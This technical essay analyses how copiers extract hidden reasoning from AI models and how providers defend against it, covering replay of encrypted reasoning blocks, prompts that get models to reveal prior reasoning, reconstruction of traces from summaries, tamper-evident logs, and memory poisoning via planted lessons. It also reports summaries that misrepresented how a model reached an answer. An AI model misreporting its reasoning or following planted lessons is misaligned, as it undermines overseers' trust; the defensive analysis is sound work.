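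Hiding all of a model's reasoning has drawbacks for users. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening a coding session's logs to read the model's reasoning and finding only a 600-character signature. Without the text, a user can't tell what personal data the model has retained or whether a shared session contains a planted instruction. The developer Simon Willison, writing about the work of Panfilov and colleagues, regretted that the providers had fixed the flaw. While it was open, outsiders could study reasoning that is normally hidden, and the researchers used some of it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with Claude.

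Summaries are supposed to make up for some of this loss. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number that misrepresented it. In one case, the summary describes Opus 4.8 working steadily through the geometry of a competition problem about distances in a pentagon. In the recovered reasoning, the model recognises the problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before working anything out. It had apparently remembered the answer, but someone who read only the summary would think the model had derived it.

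Misleading summaries are a more serious failing than incomplete ones, since a summary is useful for oversight only if it reflects how the model got its answer. But Panfilov and colleagues don't say what share of summaries were misleading, and their evidence depends on the recovered text being accurate in the relevant passages. A provider could settle the question by comparing a sample of summaries with the original traces and publishing the results.

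Panfilov and colleagues suggest two alternatives to the present arrangement. A provider could delete the reasoning after each turn, which some models already allow. This would leave no block to steal, but the model could not use its earlier reasoning in later turns. The provider could instead stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could check it for signs of misbehaviour. This would still give copiers free training material, and the provider's loss would depend on how far its older models were ahead of its competitors' current ones.

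## Binding encrypted blocks to their user and conversation

The replay flaw of 2026 existed because providers checked that a reasoning block was genuine, but not who was sending it or which conversation it belonged to. In an appendix to their paper, Panfilov and colleagues proposed adding this missing context to the block's associated data.

### The account number and the previous block

The simplest step is to write the customer's account number into each block. When the block comes back, the provider compares that number with the number of the account making the request and rejects the block if they differ. This check doesn't require the provider to store anything. If the providers had done this from the start, strangers couldn't have recovered passwords from other people's published logs.

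An account number doesn't stop customers from moving blocks between their own conversations, so each block also carries a tag. The provider computes the tag from the session and from the reasoning in the block before. Panfilov and colleagues use one symbol for both a block's reasoning and its tag, which makes their formula hard to follow. If rₙ is the reasoning in block n and tₙ is the tag attached to that block, the formula becomes

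tₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The salts are random strings. Associated data is readable, so without a secret salt, someone could guess a short piece of reasoning, hash the guess and check whether the result matches the tag.

Suppose the customer with account 17 opens session 4 and asks a model to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, one step per turn. The reasoning fills three blocks:

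- r₁: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- r₂: 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- r₃: 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21

Block 1 has no predecessor, so its tag could use a fixed starting value. Block 2 carries t₂ = H(17 ‖ 4 ‖ H(r₁ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁), and block 3 carries t₃, the same expression with r₂ in place of r₁. When the customer sends the blocks back with the next message, the provider decrypts them, recomputes t₂ and t₃, and compares the results with the tags in the blocks.

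| Replay | What the provider finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Account 18 sends block 2 | The block names account 17 | Refused |
| Account 17 sends block 2 in session 9 | The tag for session 9 differs from t₂ | Refused |
| Account 17 sends the blocks in the order 1, 3, 2 | r₁ gives t₂, but the next block carries t₃ | Refused |
| Account 17 sends the entire session again, in order | Every comparison matches | Accepted |

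The session check works only if the provider determines for itself that the request belongs to session 9. If the customer's software supplies the session number, a copier can supply the old one. Block 2 sent alone would still fail because r₁ is missing, but block 1 would pass because nothing has to come before it.

The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so a copier could keep all three blocks in order and rewrite the questions around them. Elsewhere in the paper, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a stricter version that hashes the exact prompt and everything before the block, which would catch such edits.

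All of this works only if nobody can forge a block. Providers appear to use one key for all their customers, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend a fresh random number, called a nonce, for every block. In common forms of authenticated encryption, encrypting two texts with the same key and nonce reveals how they differ and can help an attacker forge blocks.

### Shortening and branching a session

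Honest customers also change their sessions. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so software often compacts a long session by replacing old turns with a summary. Users fork a session to try two continuations from the same point, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through.

Compaction breaks the chain. If the customer's software removes block 1, the provider can no longer recompute t₂. How much this matters depends on what the provider wants to guarantee, and Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a practical scheme could have:

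- **P1, order.** If block Y depends on block X, the provider can verify that X came first.
- **P2, completeness.** Each block follows directly on the one before it, with nothing left out.
- **P3, leak monitoring.** The provider keeps comparing published text with decoded reasoning that turns up in abuse reports or support requests, and flags the account behind a match.
- **P4, single use.** The provider never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or any other.

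Removing block 1 violates completeness but not order. To preserve order after compaction, Panfilov and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree with the blocks as its leaves. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the digests of the three blocks, the root is

R = H(H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃)

The provider keeps R. After compaction, the customer's software sends blocks 2 and 3 along with d₁, a short digest that stands in for the missing block. The provider computes d₂ and d₃ itself and rebuilds the root. If the rebuilt root matches R, blocks 2 and 3 are unaltered, in the right order and next to each other. The provider can therefore verify that any unbroken run of surviving blocks is complete.

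The provider has to store a root for each session and update it with every new block, so the API is no longer stateless. But a SHA-256 root takes only 32 bytes, while the block in the earlier prime-factor example ran to 36,180 characters.

Forking a conversation branches the tree, so both continuations inherit the blocks up to the fork and each then has its own root. Customers can also switch models mid-conversation, because the tag doesn't include a model. This is convenient, but it leaves open the route from a strong model to a weaker one that made the original attack so cheap. Panfilov and colleagues separately suggest rejecting any block that a different model produced, which would close that route but also prevent customers from switching models mid-conversation.

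Leak monitoring is a search, while the other measures are cryptographic checks. It could catch a theft that they missed, but only if the provider has some of the reasoning to compare with. It won't find text that a copier uses to train a student model but never publishes.

### A copier who replays its own blocks

The account check protects customers from one another, but it does not normally stop a distiller. A distiller usually asks its own questions and receives its own blocks, so the account number matches.

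Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the chain doesn't stop someone who replays an entire session in order and then persuades a model to write out the reasoning. They argue that it makes the attack harder, because the copier needs the full session instead of a single block. This makes very little difference to a distiller. Someone collecting solutions to mathematics problems, for example, can ask each one in a new session, so the full session is just one question and one block.

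Allowing each block to be used only once would stop this, but it would also stop ordinary conversations, because many customers' programs resend the whole history with each request. The published sessions described earlier averaged 47 blocks. If each request in such a session returned every earlier block, the software would submit blocks 1,081 times, and the provider would have to refuse the 1,035 submissions that were repeats.

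Single use also conflicts with forking, which Panfilov and colleagues want to support. Both branches of a fork begin with the same blocks, so those blocks have to be used twice. Even a customer who resends a request after losing the connection would break the rule. The rule makes more sense where the provider stores the history and the customer sends only what is new.

A milder measure in the same paper is to watch for accounts that submit the same block in many unrelated sessions. This might expose a copier who needs dozens of attempts per trace, but one who succeeds on the first attempt would look like a customer returning to an old conversation.

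### Blocks issued before the repair

New tags don't protect the blocks already in circulation, including those in the 6,708 public sessions that Panfilov and colleagues collected. For these, they propose key rotation, in which the provider switches to a new encryption key and refuses every block made under the old one. Published blocks then become permanently unreadable, but so do those of honest customers who want to resume a long task they paused.

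To soften this, the provider could accept both kinds of block for a fixed period and let customers submit their archives for conversion to the new format. Old blocks would stay exposed until the period ended. The provider would convert a session only after confirming that the customer owned it, and because old blocks carry no account number, it would have to confirm this from its own records. That would be difficult for a provider that kept nothing from the original conversation.

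### Storing the reasoning or deleting it

The provider could avoid much of this by keeping the reasoning and giving the customer only a random reference number. A published log would then contain no encrypted reasoning to attack. Panfilov and colleagues say this rules out replay and extraction altogether, which seems too strong because a copier can resend a reference number just as it can resend a block. The provider still has to check who is asking, from which session and through which model. Those checks are easier when the provider holds the record, and the provider can refuse old references without asking customers to convert anything.

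Storage looks manageable, since a million traces as long as the 36,180-character block would fill about 36 gigabytes. Customers who forbid the provider to keep their data are a harder problem, although that option is already becoming more limited for the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company must retain data from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly authorises an exception.

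Deleting the reasoning after each turn, which recent versions of the open model Qwen allow, leaves no reasoning to steal, but the model loses its record of why it did things. This happened by accident in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In March 2026, Anthropic changed the tool to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also kept the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

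This was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort that month, and the bug sometimes removed reasoning in the middle of a turn, which a deliberate policy needn't do. Still, the incident suggests that deleting reasoning is a poor choice for long programming tasks. The loss may be slight for a chatbot that answers separate questions.

### The restrictions Anthropic introduced

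Anthropic left the encrypted blocks with the customer but restricted where they work. KultureGeek reports the measures Anthropic described in October 2026. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August could no longer change the earlier context of a conversation. Older models, which have weaker safeguards, could no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. For Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that had requested a block could use it.

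By December the measures covered more models, as Anthropic's support page shows.

| Model | Accounts that can't edit the context before a block | Does the block work only in its own account or a linked one? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Opened since 31 August 2026 | No |

The editing check compares the developer's standing instructions, the list of available tools and every earlier message with what they were when the model wrote the block. It is stricter than the formula with the tags, which would not detect it if the customer in the example changed 1071 to 1072 in the first message. Under the editing check, all three blocks would fail. The API then returns an error, unless the developer has set it to drop the blocks and answer without them.

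Forking still works, because both branches share an unchanged beginning, and customers can resend the same history as often as they like. Software that compacts its own sessions has more trouble, because it changes the earlier messages. Anthropic offers to do the compacting instead, summarising old turns and keeping the latest ones word for word. It has also added a way to change the tools during a session without changing earlier messages. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, advises developers moving to Fable 5.1 to return the blocks unchanged and log any that the API drops.

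According to Anthropic's developer documentation, only Fable 5.1 or a newer model can read a block from Fable 5.1. A customer who switches from it to Opus 5.5 continues without the earlier reasoning, but Anthropic notes that Fable can read its old blocks again if the customer switches back. The same documentation still lists Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 as able to read each other's blocks. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated their attack on this pair, so something other than a ban on sharing between the two models probably stopped it, perhaps a filter on the requests.

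If a block arrives from an unlinked account, the API ignores it without returning an error. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. The rule protects people whose logs leak and prevents a distiller from moving harvested blocks to a new account after a ban. But if an intermediary serves all its customers through one account, the check can't distinguish between them.

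For a provider trying to catch copiers, the main benefit is that the evidence ends up in one place. When both the account and model restrictions apply, the account that collected a block, or a linked one, also has to send the suspicious request, and to a model that is probably better at refusing. Models can differ considerably in how well they resist. Panfilov and colleagues needed one fixed prompt to extract reasoning through Haiku 4.5, but several different prompts and repeated attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest OpenAI model that suited their purpose.

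The remaining gap is that accounts opened before 31 August can still edit earlier context on every model in the table except Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but the rule gives resellers a reason to seek out older ones.

### Asking the model, or rebuilding the reasoning from its answers

A copier can also pass all of these checks by using its own account, keeping the same model, leaving the history unchanged and adding a new message that asks for the earlier reasoning. The model has to read the block, so only its refusal or a filter then protects the text. Panfilov and colleagues treat this as a matter for training. Anthropic relies partly on its classifier, which has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning or repeat it between special markers. According to KultureGeek, the classifier covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and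 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 in October. Less advanced models didn't necessarily have the same protection.

Other copiers never touch a block. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, give the details of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they guessed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini from its visible text. They worked in three stages:

1. They took 10,000 questions that DeepSeek-R1, an open model with readable reasoning, had already answered. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote a summary of each trace in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They then trained a copy of Qwen to work backwards, minimising −log P(trace | question, answer, summary).
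2. They sent 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173.28, and gave its answers and summaries to the model from the first stage. It wrote a full reasoning trace for each.
3. They trained a student, also Qwen2.5-7B, to produce the invented trace followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answer.

The invented traces differ from the real ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1 so that they could compare the results with real traces. A version trained on a much weaker model's reasoning wrote about 5,000 tokens per trace, compared with about 6,100 for R1. The match in shared words was 53 on a scale from 0 to 100.

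The student learned from them all the same. These are its scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| What the student trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% |
| Traces invented from the answers alone | 71.8% |
| Traces invented from the answers and summaries | 76.0% |

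The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% overstates what the copier gained. Training on answers alone had made the student worse, so the improvement over the original student is 4.8 points. The copier also had DeepSeek-R1's traces before it queried OpenAI, and training on those alone gave 72.2%. Querying GPT-5.4 mini added 3.8 points, or 19 problems out of 500. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, did better on R1's traces, with 59.6% against 52.4%. R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so the copier had little to gain from querying it.

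Testing with a weaker helper gives a better idea of the threat to a leading model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Training the Qwen student directly on this helper's traces lowered its score to 63.2%, but when they used the traces only to train the inventing model, the student reached 73.2%. On JEEBench, a set of harder questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the corresponding scores were 19.7% and 31.6%. With this helper, most of the benefit must have come from GPT-5.4 mini's visible text. In a separate series with the stronger helper, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%. The method did not improve Qwen's programming.

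Much of the attack's success seems to have depended on the summaries. Without them, the invented traces were slightly less useful on MATH500 than the R1 traces the copier already had. A provider could therefore weaken this attack by withholding summaries, but its customers would lose their only view of how the model reached an answer.

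## Encrypted, tamper-evident logs and replay buffers

Customers hold the encrypted reasoning blocks, while the provider keeps its own log of interactions. Anthropic's case against the companies it accused of distillation relies largely on such logs, and outsiders have to trust that nobody has changed them. An intruder or a dishonest employee may also have reasons to change them. Cryptographers developed ways to detect such changes in the 1990s.

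### Schneier and Kelsey's evolving keys

In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a computer that keeps a log but might fall to an attacker at any time. A better-protected computer checks the log now and then. The two share a secret starting key, A₀. To write record j, which has type Wⱼ and contents Dⱼ, the logging computer takes four steps:

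1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret and the record's type: Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key" ‖ Wⱼ ‖ Aⱼ).
2. It encrypts Dⱼ with Kⱼ and extends a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ encrypted Dⱼ ‖ Wⱼ).
3. It computes a message authentication code, Zⱼ, from Yⱼ and Aⱼ. This is a kind of digest that only someone with the key can produce.
4. It replaces the secret with Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ) and destroys Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

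Each stored record contains its type, its encrypted contents, Yⱼ and Zⱼ. The hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds A₅₀₁ but can't work out A₅₀₀. The attacker therefore can't read the first 500 records or forge replacements for them. The protected computer still has A₀ and can calculate every later key from it.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the attacker can make the computer log anything, and that no cryptography can prevent the attacker from deleting records. A log can at most ensure that the other computer eventually detects the deletion.

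If an AI provider runs both computers, the design protects the log from intruders but not from the provider, which could use A₀ to forge a new log. Giving A₀ to an outside auditor would solve that problem but would also let the auditor read every customer's conversations. Giving outsiders a digest of the log is simpler.

### Four records and a published digest

Suppose a log records how many requests account 17 sent in each of four hours. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, this example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule that multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the new record, and keeps the last two digits.

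| Hour | Requests | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 × 12 + 40 = 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 × 76 + 35 = 263 | 63 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 × 63 + 50 = 239 | 39 |

If someone changes the 40 to a 4, the checker detects the change because it calculates 40 for the second digest but finds 76 in the log. If someone deletes the second record, the checker detects the deletion because the third record now follows a digest of 12, which gives 71 instead of 63.

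Now suppose someone deletes the last two records. The log still contains 12 and 40, and their digests, 12 and 76, are correct. Nothing in the log shows that there were ever records for hours 3 and 4.

Publishing the digest 39 at the end of hour 4, somewhere the log's owner can't change it, fixes this. The shortened log ends in 76, so the checker knows that something is missing. The published digest also exposes a more careful forger, who changes the 40 to a 4 and recalculates everything after it. The resulting chain of 12, 40, 55 and 15 is consistent, but it ends in 15 instead of 39. Under the toy rule, the forger could get back to 39 by changing the last record to 74, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

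Records written since the last published digest remain exposed, so a provider that publishes a digest every hour could lose up to an hour of records unnoticed. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) adds the number of records to each published digest so that a checker can see that the log has become shorter. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) instead encrypts the authentication codes, so an intruder who cuts the log short can't recover an earlier code to match the remaining records.

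*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested these attacks on a log of 10,000 events, tampering at ten positions that included the last two. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, presumably missing only the final record. It detected no forks, in which the log's owner keeps two complete versions and shows them to different people. Publishing the digests externally raised detection to 100% for every attack. The results follow from the arithmetic, so the small number of positions matters less than it would in most experiments.

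### A log of decisions about a model

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the hash chain to a model's whole lifecycle. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations that information is scattered across emails and configuration files.

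Each record holds an identifier, the time, the system and person responsible, the type of event, and labels for the model, data set and deployment. It also holds the previous record's digest, its own digest, an optional signature and a field for details. The first record has "GENESIS" in place of a previous digest. Approvals and waivers go into the same chain as training runs. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports how many records it examined and where the first mismatch occurred.

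Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The four-record example shows that recalculation can't rule out truncation unless an outside party holds a recent digest, which their design offers as an option. They describe the overhead as modest but don't report measurements, and their prototype leaves out encryption.

For customer requests, the prototype records digests of the request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. This is good for privacy but limits what an investigator can do after an extraction campaign. If a suspicious training set turns up, the provider can hash the answers in it and look for exact matches in the log, but it can't use the digests to find out what a copier asked.

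### Conversations that branch

In a simple chain, each record has only one successor, but a chatbot conversation branches whenever the user edits an old question or asks for a new answer. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, designed a log for such conversations, partly because chat records already appear in court as evidence. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, for example, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as a sign of his intent.

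A record in VCT (short for Verifiable Conversation Transcript) is one question with its answer:

digest = H(previous digest ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ file details ‖ time)

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, asks for an explanation, and then has the model write a second version of the explanation. The two versions form separate branches, each starting from the digest of the first exchange. A Merkle tree combines the branches' final digests into a root for the conversation. Another tree combines the conversation roots into one account root, which both the user and the provider sign.

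The user's device needs to keep only the latest account root and its signatures. When the conversation continues, the provider sends the new record and the digests needed to get from the old root to the new one. The device recalculates the root and signs only if it matches. A user's phone and laptop can also compare roots. If the provider has shown them incompatible histories, the two signed roots are evidence of it.

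Xing and colleagues timed a prototype on a laptop, leaving out the network and the model. An ordinary change means adding an exchange, branching, or starting or deleting a conversation.

| Account | Ordinary change | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| At most one conversation, very short text | about 0.3 ms | about 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short text | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
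| 100 conversations, very short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, 21 KB per exchange | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

With realistic exchanges of 21 KB, the digests and signatures added 0.9% to storage. An update of a few milliseconds hardly matters when a model takes seconds to answer, but the update time grows roughly in proportion to the number of conversations. Anthropic's figures for the summer imply that an Alibaba account may have sent about 43,000 requests. If each request were a separate conversation, an update would take around three seconds at the same rate of growth. The prototype is slow because it recalculates more than it has to. A tree with 43,000 leaves has only about 16 levels, and a better implementation would update one digest at each level.

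### What a log is good for after a theft

A log helps a provider link accounts that it failed to link at the time. Suppose a provider finds in June that 40 accounts paid with the same card. If it still has the traffic from April, it can check whether those accounts had divided up one set of questions, even if the accounts have since been closed. It can also run old traffic through a detector that didn't exist in April. The MMD detector described earlier fails when its reference traffic contains extraction queries, and a log would let the provider rebuild that reference without queries from accounts it later identified as extracting the model.

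A provider can also use the log to work out what the copier took. If it finds 100,000 programming answers and no medical ones, the student model probably gained programming skill. This requires the log to contain the full text or at least a good description of it.

A provider that publishes a digest of its logs before a dispute can answer the suspicion that it invented its evidence. For example, if it publishes a Merkle root on 1 June and sues in September, it can produce only the relevant records, with a short proof for each, and keep other customers' conversations private. The court can confirm that the records have not changed since 1 June. The provider could still have written false records, but it would have had to plan the forgery before the dispute began.

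VCT's double signature makes such a forgery harder, since the provider can't sign for the customer. However, it doesn't identify the customer. A copier who opened an account under a false name has signed only as that account, and the provider still needs payment records or network addresses to connect it to a company. (The signed receipts that a provider can give to users are the subject of the next section.)

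A tamper-evident log does not stop a copier's queries, because it records them in the same way as anyone else's. Schneier and Kelsey saw their log as a way to detect fraud and convict the guilty, with the legal system as the deterrent. That deterrent works less well against companies in another country, which may not expect to face an American court.

### A stolen log is a ready training set

Keeping a log also creates something worth stealing. A copier who queries the API has to write questions, open accounts, pay for the answers and avoid detection. A thief who takes the provider's log gets the questions and answers already paired, along with any readable reasoning traces the provider stores. At 21 KB each, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February would take about 336 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

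A hash chain doesn't protect stored records from theft, because a thief can copy them without altering them. The provider has to encrypt the records or avoid keeping them. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting the stored exchanges of AI systems once they are no longer needed.

How much encryption helps depends on where the keys are. If the logging server keeps one key for everything, an intruder who takes over the server gets both the records and the key. Schneier and Kelsey's design avoids this by destroying each key after use, so the server can't decrypt its earlier records. This also prevents it from running last month's traffic through a new detector. Another machine must get the old keys to do that, and while it has them, it is as attractive a target as the original server.

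A provider can reduce the risk by giving each investigator only some of the keys. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the key depends on the record's type, so a team that links accounts could receive the keys for payment records but not for conversations. An investigator who requests a key under the wrong type gets one that doesn't work.

### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

Customers may ask a provider to delete their data, but deleting a record from the middle of a chain looks like tampering. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) offers a solution as part of aiAuthZ, a gateway that checks whether a user is allowed to do what an AI agent is attempting on their behalf.

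The gateway logs each decision and encrypts the sensitive contents with a master key. Its hash chain covers a digest of the contents instead of the encrypted contents. To erase a record, the gateway clears the encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The row and its digest stay, so every later link in the chain still verifies. An auditor can still see that account 17 made a request at 10:00 and what the gateway decided, but not the text of the request.

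Erased text may still be recoverable from its digest or from backups. If the text was a ten-digit phone number, someone with the digest could try all ten billion possibilities in seconds on a good graphics card. Adding a long random value to the text before computing the digest, and deleting that value along with the text, would prevent this. A backup made before the erasure still contains the encrypted text, and the master key still decrypts it. If each record had its own key, the provider could make every copy unreadable by destroying that key.

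Kodathala acknowledges that the design fails if an attacker takes over the gateway completely, and that only a digest kept elsewhere would reveal a rewrite of the whole log.

### Customers who want nothing kept

If a provider has promised customers that it will store nothing, keeping security logs would break that promise, even if the logs were erased later. But if the provider keeps the promise completely, someone copying the model can choose the same option and leave very little evidence.

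Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models is a compromise between keeping enough records to investigate extraction and limiting how much a thief could steal. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in June lasted 45 days. Under a strict 30-day limit, a provider that discovered such a campaign on its last day would already have deleted the records from the first two weeks. Keeping everything for a year would solve that, but a thief could then take a year of customers' conversations instead of a month.

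Another compromise is to store less about each request. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping technical details rather than the text where possible, removing personal information, and recording who views the log. The account, time, length and a digest of each answer would be enough to link accounts and recognise an exact copy, but not to re-run a detector that compares the meaning of queries. A digest is still retained data, so whether keeping it breaks the promise depends on the contract's terms.

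### Replay buffers and where their examples came from

Systems that keep learning after release must also protect their replay buffer, the store of old examples that they retrain on. Encryption can protect the buffer from theft and reveal tampering, but an attacker may still be able to plant a bad example through normal input, such as a web page or message that the system reads. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the system encrypts the planted example like any other.

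An insider may be able to harm a model without planting false data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls only which stored examples the system practises on. The number of examples in each round is fixed, so choosing more of one kind leaves fewer of the others. On several image-recognition tests, this made models forget more of what they had learned, even when the mix stayed close enough to normal to pass most audits. Every example was genuine, so neither encryption nor a record of its origin would have prevented the attack. An auditor would need to reproduce the selection, for instance from a random seed that the operator had committed to in advance.

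Records of origin are more useful against planted examples. The best evidence comes from a related kind of memory, in which an AI agent saves lessons from past tasks and looks them up later without changing its weights. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a system called CURATOR that gives each saved lesson a score:

score = (expected value − λ × estimated harm) / size in bytes

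The estimate of harm includes a penalty for doubtful origin, which depends on whether the lesson came from the agent itself, another agent or an outside source, how often the lesson has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction. λ sets how heavily harm counts. Suppose λ is 1 and two lessons are the same size. A genuine one has a value of 0.6 and a harm of 0.2, while a planted one has a value of 0.9 and a harm of 1.1. The planted lesson ranks first by value alone because its author wrote it to look useful. When harm is included, the genuine lesson scores 0.4 and the planted one scores −0.2, so the planted one is excluded.

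Planted lessons steered the agent on about 80% of the attacker's chosen questions without the penalty for origin and on none with it, whether the attacker planted two lessons or fifteen. In ordinary use, the penalty barely changed the agent's accuracy, which was 60.5% with it and 60.4% without. On a physical set-up with two robot arms and a hub that exchanged lessons by radio, the penalty cut the attack's success rate from 64% to 3%.

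The results were worse when the attacker forged the label to make a planted lesson look like the agent's own. With fifteen such lessons, the attack succeeded 30% of the time. The other parts of the penalty still caught many of these lessons, since a planted lesson often reads like an instruction. An attacker who also disguised the wording might succeed more often.

Signing the labels would make them harder to forge, but a correctly signed entry could still be based on malicious content. If an agent reads a malicious web page and summarizes it, an honest signature would only confirm that the agent wrote the summary. To be useful, the record would also have to list what the agent had read before writing it.

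## Signed outputs and inference receipts

A provider can sign the answers it sends out as well as the logs it keeps. The signature lets anyone who receives an answer check who issued it and whether someone has changed it since. The designers of these signed records mostly wanted to help readers and customers. Whether the records also help the owner of a copied model depends on what happens to them after the answer leaves the provider.

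### What a C2PA manifest signs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a format for attaching signed statements to pictures, video and text. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements assertions. Software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with the key of whoever is vouching for the content. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

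Suppose a provider attaches a manifest to the answer "The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21." One assertion in the manifest contains the digest of that sentence, and another labels it as the output of a trained model. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests adding a link to the model's credentials. The manifest can also include the prompt.

The reader's software hashes the sentence and compares the result with the digest in the manifest. If someone has changed 21 to 22, the two don't match. A forger who also replaces the digest breaks the signature. A forger who signs the new manifest with a different key gets past both checks, so the software also has to confirm that the key belongs to the provider. The provider can still name the wrong model, because it writes the assertions itself.

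Plain text, unlike an image file, has no obvious place to store a manifest. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification offers three methods for text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold the manifest in its code, a program can hold it in a comment, and plain text can hold it in invisible characters.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors. They normally choose between two forms of the preceding character, such as the plain and coloured versions of a symbol. The C2PA scheme uses one selector for each possible value of a byte, so a manifest of 2,000 bytes becomes about 2,000 invisible characters in the text. Copying and pasting the text usually preserves them. To check the digest, software removes the invisible characters and hashes what remains.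 *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a programming library for this scheme, describes a function that strips the manifest and leaves the visible text unchanged.

Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the scheme uses the selectors in a way the Unicode Standard doesn't allow. They suspect that the hurry is partly due to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form.

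A manifest can also state that nobody may use the model or its output to train other models. C2PA's guidance offers this option to providers worried about extraction. A copier who has seen the statement can't easily claim ignorance, but it doesn't make the output any harder to train on.

The same guidance suggests checking signatures on inputs. It argues that if a camera signs each photograph, an image classifier's operator can be confident that a signed input isn't part of an extraction attempt. This check would exclude the computer-generated pictures that PRADA was designed to catch. But in the proof-of-work tests described earlier, the copiers with suitable real photographs trained the best student models, and a camera would sign those photographs. Chatbot customers type their questions, so no camera can sign them.

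### What an inference receipt contains

With a C2PA manifest, the reader has to trust the provider about which model ran. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record that relies partly on the hardware instead. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's record of the draft, dated 5 July 2026, lists it as a work in progress. The draft expires in January 2027 unless Tsyrulnikov renews it.

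The software that runs the model has to be inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware produces an attestation document, a signed list of digests of the software it loaded. The software creates a signing key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in the same document. After each answer, the software signs a receipt, typically smaller than a kilobyte, with the private key.

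| Field in the receipt | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the model's files | Compare it with a digest known to be right |
| Digest of the request | Hash the question again |
| Digest of the response | Hash the answer again |
| Digest of the attestation document | Obtain the document, hash it and verify the hardware maker's signature |
| Digests of the loaded software | Compare them with the attestation document and with approved versions |
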